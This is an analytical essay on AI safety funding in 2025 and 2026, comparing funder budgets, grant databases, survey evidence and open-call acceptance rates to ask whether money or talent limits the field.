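Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* covers more funders than McAleese did, and its compilers went beyond public databases to job advertisements, forum posts and private conversations. The 2025 figures add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 72%. The evidence behind them varies a lot:

| Funder | 2025 figure | Where it comes from | What could be wrong |
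|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | Public grant lists of two of its funds | Some grants are missing, and one of the funds covers more than AI |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | A post by a staff member | A job advertisement says $75 million, but for all causes |
| SFF | $35 million | Published recommendations | Some of the money depended on other donors giving first |
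| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | An estimate | The fund publishes no yearly totals |
| LTFF | $1.2 million | Public grant database | The database has gaps in other years |

Coefficient Giving's figure illustrates the difficulty. Manifund calculated it by adding $324.3 million from the fund for work on advanced AI to $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. The second amount had been $97 million two weeks before 1 October 2026, and apparently fell because Coefficient Giving had changed the dates or categories of some grants. That $12 million revision is twice what Manifund sent to projects in 2025. Coefficient Giving also reported committing $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building that year, more than the total on the public list for its whole advanced AI fund.

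The LTFF's public database lists 700 grants, but EA Funds' payout chart shows 823. The 123 missing grants were worth $4.9 million, or 14% of everything the LTFF gave. They averaged about $40,000, so a search of public records is most likely to miss the small grants that matter most to individual researchers.

Manifund warns that some money appears more than once in its table but doesn't expect this to change the overall picture. That is right for the total, because Coefficient Giving is so much bigger than the other funders, but double counting matters more for the small funders. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to BlueDot Impact can appear in its own 2025 total and again in BlueDot's 2026 total, when BlueDot gives some of it to individuals. Coefficient Giving also refers donors to Longview's funds and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so two advisers could both count one gift.

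To make such questions easier to answer, Manifund built Trace, a searchable grant database (*Announcing Trace*, 2026). It fills gaps with rough estimates, labeled as such. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Trace covered $2.8 billion when it launched in August 2026 and $3.5 billion by November. The increase may include both new grants and old ones that Manifund had only just found, so the database's growth doesn't reliably show how fast the field is growing.

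An omission can also reverse a trend. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) pointed out that the charity evaluator GiveWell expected to give $155 million more that year than the data showed, and thought the correction would significantly affect many of the conclusions. The data also left out the private money that Longview directs, some of which goes to AI safety.

### What people in the field report

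Nobody has published a representative survey of unmet funding in AI safety. From 2017 to 2019, effective altruist organisations ran surveys that at least asked leaders to rate how much a lack of money limited them. Since 2023, most surveys have focused on hiring and research priorities, and the organisers have usually chosen respondents they knew.

Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 19 AI safety experts in 2023 for a meeting of leaders. The organisers, Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li, warned readers to treat the results as the views of experts well known to the centre's experienced staff. Such a sample would be unlikely to include applicants whom funders had repeatedly rejected.

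MATS, the training programme formerly called SERI MATS, has done the most detailed work on what organisations need. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), its staff held anonymous interviews with 31 researchers, funders and leaders, lasting 30 minutes to two hours. They found that a lack of money generally limited technical organisations with fewer than ten staff. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most needed people who could manage others. Funders of independent researchers thought there were plenty of talented applicants but wanted more of them to work on established research directions rather than speculative new ones.

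This is the clearest interview evidence for the complaint that small projects lacked money in early 2024. It also suggests that no single answer fits the whole field, because a team's main problem changes as it grows. But the interviewees were established enough for MATS to seek them out, and the report doesn't cover how much money the small organisations needed or how they would have used it. MATS also had too little information on governance organisations to include them in its analysis.

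In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers, even where funding existed. Organisations that couldn't spare anyone to train junior staff hired only people who needed little supervision. Some larger organisations had people to manage new staff but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. Teichman called the work a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

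The two MATS reports suggest that money became less of a problem for organisations between early 2024 and late 2025. The comparison is rough, because MATS spoke to fewer people the second time and covered government bodies and think tanks as well as technical teams. MATS also trains researchers and asked for donations in both reports, so it has a reason to present the field as short of well-trained people, although a shortage of supervisors is a problem for its own programme too.

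Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed a larger sample of about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They found nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. Most respondents doubted that existing research covered enough of the plausible approaches to alignment. This is evidence that some work isn't being done, but it doesn't show that a lack of money is the reason, because researchers may not know a good way to pursue the other approaches. About 80% of the respondents already had some funding, so people without funding were probably underrepresented. The survey's sponsor, the company AE Studio, also had a particular interest in neglected approaches.

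*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled people invited to a February 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The write-up says that talent, not funding, was what most limited AI safety, but this statement summarises memos that participants wrote for the summit rather than answers to a survey question about money.

The survey asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to seize power and −0.14 for preventing AI systems from taking over. A commenter suggested that some respondents wanted to increase resources for everything while others assumed a fixed total. A slightly negative average could therefore mean that the problem already had enough resources, or only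 that other problems needed them more. The commenter also estimated that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the group was selected but thought the effect was smaller than the commenter suggested.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring evidence from the previous three years, draws mostly on publications by MATS and Coefficient Giving staff. The review found almost nothing public about what policy organisations needed and no solid evidence on whether the field had enough founders. Several articles that report a shortage of experienced people may therefore be repeating the same few sources rather than providing independent evidence.

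### Counting people instead of money

Lists of who works on what can show where few people are working, but not why. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), part of a yearly series, covers the main research programmes and estimates how many people work on each. It estimates that more than 100 people work full-time on testing what AI models can do. Some programmes have only a few people, and a donor could use the list to look for neglected ones. But a programme with three people might need money or another person with the right skills, or it might be a weak idea that three people are enough to test.

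McAleese estimated in 2025 that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated the staff of each from its website. Some of the estimates are probably far off. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI with 10 people, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It lists a Cambridge centre with 25, and a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on advanced AI.

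Even an accurate count would mostly omit the people at the centre of the funding dispute. McAleese counted staff at organisations and research groups, along with a few well-known individuals, so newcomers who were living on six-month grants or had failed to get one would usually not appear. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026, roughly twice the total number of workers McAleese had counted the year before. Many of them will already have jobs or will leave the field, but a count of existing staff could still miss many potential applicants.

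A useful survey would start with a list of everyone who had applied to the main funders, remove duplicates, and pick people at random. Almost everyone would say they could use more money, so organisers could instead ask how much they had requested, what they had received from all sources, and whether they had done the work anyway, done less of it or given it up. With 200 answers, the margin of error on the share who gave up would be about 7 percentage points. It would be most important to include people who had left the field, though they would also be the hardest to reach. Reviewers would also have to judge a sample of the abandoned projects, since some weren't worth doing.

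### Two to five times as cost-effective

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that the organization can typically recommend unfunded opportunities to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the least valuable AI safety grant that Good Ventures makes. The ratio compares cost-effectiveness, so it doesn't mean that the field needs two to five times as much money.

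At first sight the claim is odd, because a funder with billions of dollars should be able to drop its weakest grant and make the better one instead. The explanation is that Good Ventures won't or can't fund some projects. Suppose six projects each cost $100,000, and Good Ventures has $300,000:

| Project | Value | Would Good Ventures consider it? |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | No |
| Q | 4 | Yes |
| R | 3 | Yes |
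| S | 2 | No |
| T | 1 | Yes |
| U | 0.8 | Yes |

Good Ventures funds Q, R and T, so its marginal grant has a value of 1. An outside donor can fund P, which is five times as good as that grant, or S, which is twice as good. A third outside gift would go to U and do less good than Good Ventures' marginal grant.

If Good Ventures became willing to consider every project, it would fund P, Q and R. Its marginal grant would then have a value of 3, and the best project left for an outside donor would be S, which is two-thirds as good. The field would have the same amount of money and the same number of unfunded projects as before. The ratio of two to five therefore measures the effect of one donor's limits. It does not measure how many dollars outsiders could give at that rate.

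The ratio can rise even as the shortage shrinks. If Good Ventures kept its limits but had $400,000, it would also fund U, and its marginal grant would have a value of 0.8. P would then be 6.25 times as good as that grant, although fewer projects would go unfunded.

Matching can also produce a high ratio. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, and policy groups can be more persuasive if their donors share their politics or nationality. If an organisation accepts a dollar from Good Ventures only when someone else also gives one, each outside dollar raises its funding by two dollars. Suppose a dollar there does *v* times as much good as a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant. The two dollars do 2*v* units of good, but Good Ventures' dollar would have done 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside gift adds 2*v* −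 1. The ratio is therefore 2 if the organisation is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and 5 if it is three times as good.

Those happen to be the ends of Todd's range for how much higher the bar was for such organisations in SFF's 2024 round. The two estimates would agree if every outside gift unlocked a match, but some organisations, like MIRI in 2025, would receive the whole match even without an extra gift.

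Coefficient Giving has seen more AI safety proposals than almost anyone, and its staff had some reason not to exaggerate, since the claim implies that their main donor is missing better projects. It also admitted in the essay that it had been slow to expand technical safety funding and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had acted sooner. But the essay was an appeal to donors giving at least $250,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving published neither the list of gifts nor the calculation, so outsiders can't check whether the figure covers $5 million or $100 million of opportunities. The figure may also have changed soon afterwards, because Good Ventures relaxed some of its limits that same month.

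### Do grantmakers undervalue advocacy?

Good projects can also go unfunded because evaluators misjudge them. Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy closed for lack of money in 2025, argued that this had happened to political advocacy. He checked the LinkedIn profiles and website biographies of the AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the LTFF, SFF and the Swiss funder Macroscopic. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. One person had spent a decade raising money for mainstream charities, three had worked at such charities for a few years, and two had held brief, unrelated jobs.

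In an earlier count, Green-Lowe had found four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on these teams. He had also estimated that US work on AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought it should have three advocates for every researcher. He thought the two ratios were connected because grantmakers with research backgrounds would feel more comfortable funding research. If he is right, funders underrate advocacy applications, and their scores and near-miss lists would understate how much good advocacy went unfunded.

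Green-Lowe sent the post to the five largest institutional funders before publishing it, and some of them corrected details, so the basic facts about their staff are probably sound. His conclusion is much less secure, because LinkedIn profiles leave things out and he decided who counted as an academic or an advocate. He also didn't compare how grantmakers with different backgrounds had judged the same application, which would be the most direct test. He had just lost his own funding, so he had a personal reason to think that grantmakers undervalued advocacy.

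A governance grantmaker gave a different explanation in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, saying that experienced people are scarce and often more useful elsewhere, so funders tend to hire younger people who share their aims. The grantmaker also thought that advocacy experience taught less than one might expect, because even advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked and often disagree with one another. The grantmaker had started the job early in their career, so they also had a personal interest in the answer.

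Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring rubrics like those he had used for homelessness grants. One awarded up to eight points for providing the promised number of apartments and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Funders can count apartments, but Green-Lowe himself argued that AI governance offers very little feedback of that kind. Applicants could see from a rubric what a funder wanted, and others could criticise the funder's priorities, but they could not learn from it whether advocacy deserved more points than research.

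The 2026 summit survey gives some independent support for his view of priorities. When asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. The sample has the same selection problem as before, but not all the respondents were advocates looking for money.

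### Why low spending does not measure the gap

Low spending on AI safety is often cited as evidence that the field is short of money. Coefficient Giving's 2025 essay estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change as to AI safety and security. Its climate figure was $9 billion to $15 billion for 2023, which implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. That is about six to nine times the $81 million that McAleese found from the three main funds in the same year. Much of the difference must come from what each estimate includes, and a gap calculated by subtracting either one from an ideal budget would be just as uncertain.

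The main problem, which better data would not solve, is that spending depends on the supply of good projects as well as money. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving explained that many useful activities had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders weren't receiving promising applications. Examples included policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI companies from theft. Spending on these was low, but a larger grant budget would not have raised it much unless people had held back from applying because they expected rejection.

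The field's history is the best evidence against using total spending to estimate the funding gap. The field spent about $9 million in 2017, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that McAleese cites, and by mid-2018 the LTFF had more than $1 million unspent. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF gave about $80 million in total, yet the LTFF was holding back grants that its managers had already judged worth making. Someone who knew only the two totals would have guessed that money was scarcer in 2017.

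## 2025 and 2026: large open calls and their acceptance rates

Spending totals don't show how many applicants were turned down. Open calls are a better source because the funder can count the applications. Open Philanthropy opened a large call for technical research proposals in early 2025, and its announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, described the call as partly an experiment to understand demand for funding.

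Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy encouraged people to send even if they doubted their project fitted. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. According to Coefficient Giving, grants could range from credits for experiments on a commercial model to the start-up costs of a new research organisation.

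The call closed on 15 April 2025. Its results would probably have been the best evidence yet of demand for funding, but the funder doesn't seem to have published how many expressions of interest it received or how many projects it funded. Even a full list of grants wouldn't give the number of projects, because one grant can cover several. For example, Good Ventures lists $1.1 million for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to support outside researchers working on projects related to the call.

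Other funders did publish counts. The table puts them beside some earlier rounds.

| Round | Applications | Grants | Money | Acceptance rate | What the applications column counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund open call, 2022 | about 1,700 | 69 | unknown | 4% | The open call only, which produced about a quarter of the fund's grants |
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1 million | 30% | Everything received |
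| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | about 600 | 95 | $9.62 million | 16% | Everything received, including work outside AI |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | $6.29 million | 19% | Everything, including applications rejected without a full evaluation |
| Open Philanthropy technical call, 2025 | unknown | unknown | about $40 million planned | unknown | 300-word expressions of interest |
| SFF, 2025 | unknown | 88 | $34.33 million | unknown | Mostly applications that already had a speculation grant |
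| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | about $1.65 million for the 39 grants listed | 6.4% | Proposals in any field |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | up to £27 million | under 7.5% | Everything received, from 466 institutions |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round, 2026 | over 100 | 8 | $132,000 | under 8% | Applicants on one research topic |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | $1 million | 5.7% | Applications, of which one person could send several |
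| SFF main round, 2026 | over 200 | 115 | $63.13 million | under 58% | Applications left after a first endorsement |

Apart from SFF, the recent rounds accepted between 5% and 8% of applications, roughly a quarter of the LTFF's rate in the year to March 2023. The Future Fund accepted only 4% while it was trying hard to spend money, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that money became about four times as scarce. Open calls in other fields can have even lower acceptance rates. Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that funders gave $5.44 million to 12 of nearly 500 applications, or about 2.4%.

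### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The institute wanted to bring more researchers from fields such as economics and mathematics into alignment. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications based on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the ability of the team. Staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

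An applicant therefore had about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage, and those who passed had a 59% chance at the second. The 41 proposals rejected at the second stage are the most likely to have been good work that went unfunded for lack of money, since staff had picked them out of 800 and worked on them with the applicants. UK AISI didn't explain whether it ran out of money or the reviewers found the 41 too weak.

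Outsiders can't confidently estimate the cost of the 41 projects either. By the time UK AISI announced the awards, new partners had brought the programme's funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of it had gone to the 60 projects, they would have averaged £450,000 each, and 41 more at that average would have cost about £18 million. That is probably too high, because the £27 million covers the whole programme and UK AISI planned another round in the summer. Some of the 41 may have applied again.

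A rejection here also did the applicant less harm than one from the LTFF usually did. The winners included Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and the Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make the results of AI training easier to predict. Professors who don't get such a grant still have a salary and other research. The field loses their alignment work, which may be a serious loss, but the rejection doesn't force them out of research for lack of income, as it might a newcomer.

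### The endorsed projects that grantmaking.ai did not fund

grantmaking.ai gives the most detailed view of what happened between application and grant. Its founder and funder, Anton Makiievskyi, put up $1 million in June 2026 for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an earlier post about the project, explained the choice of size: large institutions find it hard to evaluate such small grants cost-effectively, though the money can transform the prospects of an independent researcher. Three reviewers read the applications: Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research group Arb Research, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and the Manifund regrantor Marcus Abramovitch.

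| Outcome | Applications | Share of the 581 |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 143 | 25% |
| Neither screened out nor endorsed | 347 | 60% |
| Endorsed by a reviewer | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 5.7% |

Manifund, which handled the payments, reports an average grant of $30,303. If every funded project had an endorsement, 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. Funding them at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million and made the round nearly three times as large.

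The reviewers may not have chosen all 33 funded projects. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced that the people who left the best comments on applications would get $100,000 of the budget to give away. They could have picked projects that no reviewer had endorsed. At the average grant size, $100,000 pays for about three projects. If none of those three had an endorsement, 61 endorsed projects went unfunded, and funding them would have cost about $1.85 million.

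The number can't be much larger unless commenters made many tiny grants. No grant could exceed $50,000, so reviewers needed at least 18 to spend the other $900,000. If they funded only projects they had endorsed, at most 73 endorsed projects, costing $2.2 million, went unfunded. The $100,000 therefore makes little difference to the estimate.

More importantly, reviewers could endorse a project without giving up any of the budget, so someone who endorses 91 projects when there is money for about 33 has not necessarily judged that the 91st deserves $30,000. The endorsements also may not have been independent. A reader worried that reviewers would anchor on the first few comments or on familiar names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately before the discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviews from other reviewers but decided against it for this round.

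On 6 July, a week after the launch, Makiievskyi told a prospective applicant that there seemed to be an excess of funding and "not enough great applicants". He thought someone would be willing to pay the whole cost of a good application. Most applications may not have arrived by then, since the deadline for priority review was a week away. His own round, which was due to finish three weeks later, left at least 58 endorsed projects unfunded. He and the reviewers could both have been right if most of the 58 were good but few were great.

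Whether the 58 later found funding would be better evidence. The organisers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well, and two more months at that rate would have funded all of them. But in August they wrote that their plans would take time to settle, and by November they had not announced a second round. Lightcone Commons was importing the applications into a much larger round, so some of the 58 may have found a funder there. The $1.8 million is an estimate of the unfunded amount when the round ended in summer 2026, and that amount was probably lower by the winter.

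### What a single application stands for

The 581 applications came from fewer than 581 people. A week into the round, a user with several proposals asked how to submit more than one, and within hours Brooks changed the site to allow it. Someone who submits three proposals and wins one grant counts as one success and two rejections, even if they have time for only one project.

Rejection counts miss some people who need funding. One reader worked on AI safety as a volunteer alongside a full-time job. A $5,000 grant would not have changed that, but the reader would have quit the job if several funders had together pledged enough to live on. Brooks advised asking for the smallest sum that would make this possible, such as $30,000 for six months.

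ACX Grants' 2025 round accepted 6.4% of applications, almost the same share as grantmaking.ai, but most of the grants had nothing to do with AI. Five of the 39 grants that Astral Codex Ten lists concern the safety or trustworthiness of AI, and they received $165,000 of about $1.65 million. The largest of those five, $65,000, went to Good Ancestors Australia, which works with members of parliament on AI policy. The smallest paid $5,000 for computing to generate several thousand novels in which AI turns out well, on the theory that future models might learn from them.

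Alexander didn't break down the 654 applications by subject. The five grants amount to an acceptance rate of about 8% if a tenth of the applications concerned AI safety, and about 2% if a third did.

The Corrigibility Research Fund has the opposite problem, because its scope is so narrow. It funds work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down without resistance. Max Harms manages the fund for Lightcone Infrastructure. More than 100 people emailed proposals to its first round, which is a lot for such a narrow topic, and eight received an average of $16,500.

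Applying by email takes little effort, which probably attracts more long-shot applications. Many of the 100 applicants could also have sent the same idea to grantmaking.ai a few weeks earlier or later. The fund's acceptance rate also excludes the $75,000 in prizes it has paid for completed work, which is more than a third of its spending so far.

### Why SFF's rate looks so much better

SFF made 115 grants in 2026. Mowshowitz counted just over 200 evaluated applications, so more than half may have succeeded. That acceptance rate would be seven or eight times the Alignment Project's, but almost all of the difference comes from the stage at which each funder starts counting applications.

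Over 95% of the applications that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) evaluated in past rounds already had a speculation grant. Similarly, 82 of the 88 projects it recommended in 2025 already had one. SFF's evaluators may have admitted the other six themselves, under an exception that Habryka describes in *Lightcone Commons*, the post that launched the platform of that name.

The fair comparison is between rounds at the same stage:

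| Round | Passed the first filter | Of those, funded | Funded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 101 of over 800 (under 13%) | 60 of 101 (59%) | under 7.5% |
| grantmaking.ai | 91 of 581 (16%) | 33 of 91 (36%) | 5.7% |
| SFF main round, 2026 | unknown | 115 of over 200 (under 58%) | unknown |

Applicants who passed the first filter had about the same chance at SFF as at the Alignment Project. SFF's overall acceptance rate would be about 11% if its Speculators turned away 800 applications to leave 200, and close to 29% if they turned away 200. Calculating the actual rate would require the number of people who asked for a speculation grant, which would also be a better measure of demand than anything in SFF's announcements.

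The Speculators' combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began, so SFF's first filter is probably looser than it was. If more mediocre projects now reach the second stage, the success rate could have risen among all applicants while falling among those evaluated.

### A budget that grows with the round

SFF has also exceeded its own forecasts two years running. In 2025 it expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million and recommended $34.33 million. In 2026 it expected $14 million to $28 million for the main round and recommended $63.13 million. The biggest surprise was the group of evaluators on its Freedom Track, which SFF had expected to direct $2 million to $4 million and which directed $31.22 million. (Applicants can ask for consideration by evaluators who specialise in freedom or fairness. In 2025 those evaluators often funded projects outside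 their specialty, so the track is a poor guide to a project's subject.)

A funder that increases its budget when good applications arrive doesn't have to raise its bar. In the example of the ten invented projects, two better applicants raised the bar from 2.4 to 3.0 because the budget was fixed at $600,000. If the funder had added the $250,000 those two applicants asked for, it could have funded them and kept the bar at 2.4. Its rejections would then reflect where it chose to set the bar, and would be weak evidence that it ran out of money.

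SFF's method allows for this because the funder can adjust the final amounts after seeing the evaluators' assessments. A strong set of applications can therefore lead the funder to give more than planned.

But a simpler explanation for the 2026 figures is that Moskovitz joined Tallinn that year as SFF's second funder. Tallinn paid for $34.10 million of the total and Moskovitz for $29.03 million. Tallinn had supported $34.33 million in 2025, when he was the only funder, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. SFF's annual totals had also changed fairly little before 2026: $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025.

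This suggests that Tallinn has a rough yearly sum in mind and SFF forecasts cautiously, rather than that the budget grows to fund every good application. If so, SFF's bar fell in 2026 mainly because Moskovitz contributed, and it would have been considerably higher without his money. The 2025 list of what another $5 million or $15 million would have funded is further evidence that Tallinn's money was limited.

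Low forecasts may themselves deter applicants. An organisation that needs $1 million might reasonably decide not to compete for a share of $14 million when it would have competed for a share of $63 million. Nobody can count the applicants deterred this way.

Some applications failed at SFF in 2026 even though its evaluators wanted to fund them. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, admitted in September that the company had not passed on some of the evaluators' recommendations, and that confusion in the process had caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. After publishing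 the results, SFF also withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable.

More money would not have helped these applicants at SFF, because the evaluators had already backed their applications. Another funder with different rules about public statements might have supported them. They resemble the organisations that lost Good Ventures' support in 2024, except that here the intermediary objected, with or instead of the donor.

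### Funders without an application form

The acceptance rates in the table cover only funders that invite applications, but much of the field's money comes from funders that generally don't. Manifund estimates that five funders that don't take general applications (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, the Astralis Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund) will together give about $690 million in 2026. Macroscopic lets people email it but doesn't answer most proposals, and Longview occasionally opens a call on a particular topic. The six funders in Manifund's table that do take general applications, including SFF and Lightcone Commons, expect to give about $142 million.

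These funders have no acceptance rate, because they look for projects themselves. Their staff may fund eight organisations after considering ten or a hundred, and never tell the ones they reject. An established organisation that such a fund already knows can get funded without entering any open call. Newcomers usually have to apply through open calls, so the rates in the table describe their chances better than those of the field as a whole.

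A programme can also take applications continuously and report only the grants it makes. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, several times as many as all the 2025 and 2026 rounds in the table combined, but Manifund's digest doesn't give the number of applications. These grants average about $7,200, so they would add little to a dollar total for the open rounds. They are still probably the most important grants of the year for a student who wants to know how hard it is to get a first one.

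### Applications written by AI

Language models have made it much easier to produce a plausible proposal, which could increase the number of applications without increasing the amount of good work. Suppose a call receives 200 applications and funds 20, and its reviewers have 100 hours to read them. The acceptance rate is 10%, and each application gets 30 minutes. If 300 more proposals arrive the next year, all written by AI and none worth funding, the acceptance rate falls to 4% and rejections rise from 180 to 480, although the number of good projects that need money hasn't changed. But each application now gets only 12 minutes, so reviewers will start to miss good ones.

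The clearest account of this from a funder comes from outside AI safety. NLnet (2026), a foundation that supports open internet technology, had allowed applicants to make moderate use of language models if they documented it. In October 2026, after processing thousands of applications under that rule, it banned the use of AI to write proposals, except by applicants who need it for accessibility. Michiel Leenaars, its director of strategy, described "an avalanche of additional proposals lacking maturity and relevance". Proposals involving AI were much worse on the whole, and NLnet's experts found them tiring and demotivating to read.

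There is little evidence of a similar flood of applications in AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results* reports 656 applications in the first round of ACX Grants in 2021, compared with 654 in 2025, although chatbots became widely available between the two rounds. Changes in publicity or public interest may have hidden an effect. Alexander also wrote that a few of the 2025 applicants were suffering from "LLM psychosis", a popular name for delusions that people develop or deepen in conversations with a chatbot.

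The share of applications that funders rejected early has not obviously risen either. grantmaking.ai screened out 25% in 2026. The LTFF rejected about the same share without a full evaluation between January 2022 and April 2023, when few applicants can have used a chatbot. However, the two funders may have screened for different things, and a competent AI-written proposal could pass the first screen and take up a reviewer's time later. AI-written applications may have inflated some of the counts in the table, but the published numbers don't show that they account for the low acceptance rates.

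Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions to Project Tailwind, its call for founders, if they appear to be AI-generated or have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI. This saves staff time, but the filter can mistake the work of someone who writes stiffly or in a second language for AI output. It can also reject a good project because a capable engineer used a model to polish the English. However, when an applicant has no track record, the proposal is the reviewer's main evidence of how that person thinks, and AI-written prose hides that evidence.

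Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September that the organisers of a British cybersecurity call had used AI to reject half the applications before any human read them. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funded the call, also backs the Alignment Project. Ten days after the first article, following a backlash from researchers, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE, which had run the call, would look again at every application. An acceptance rate calculated before that reassessment would have counted the AI's rejections in the same way as rejections by an expert panel.

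## 2026: much more money, and a dispute about what is scarce

AI safety funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Good projects still struggled, and people in the field disagree about why. Some think there are too few grantmakers to find and check projects. Others think too few organisations could use large sums, or that money is still short for particular kinds of work.

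### Budgets by funder

In its November bulletin, Manifund set out what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and what it would probably give in 2026. Most of the 2026 figures are estimates:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess based on grants in preparation |
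| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a job page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet open | $45 million | Its forecast for its first round |
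| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11 million | Grants up to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | about $10 million | A €50 million pledge spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Donations up to 1 November, scaled to a full year |
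| LTFF and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million | Mostly what the LTFF had left |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million and the 2026 column to about $1.85 billion. The figures for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis are targets or guesses, but the total without them still rises from $476 million to $1.2 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is the hardest to judge. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the foundation had put the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of a programme on "AI resilience". In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme, but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so some of the $250 million will not pay for AI safety in the usual sense.

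Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its own count of commitments to technical safety, security and field-building, which allows a fairer comparison than Manifund's, rose from $351 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its public grant lists made funding appear to have fallen because several of the biggest recent grants were missing. In mid-October, they showed 88 grants worth $287 million for 2026, compared with 232 worth $409 million for 2025.

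These are commitments, and some will pay for work in later years. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and the $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Grants have also become much larger. By September, more than half of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving had ever made for global catastrophic risks dated from 2026. A budget can triple through grants this large without doing much for someone who wants six months' salary.

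### The gifts expected from AI wealth

Coefficient Giving was spending faster partly because it expected other donors to follow. It wrote that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years.

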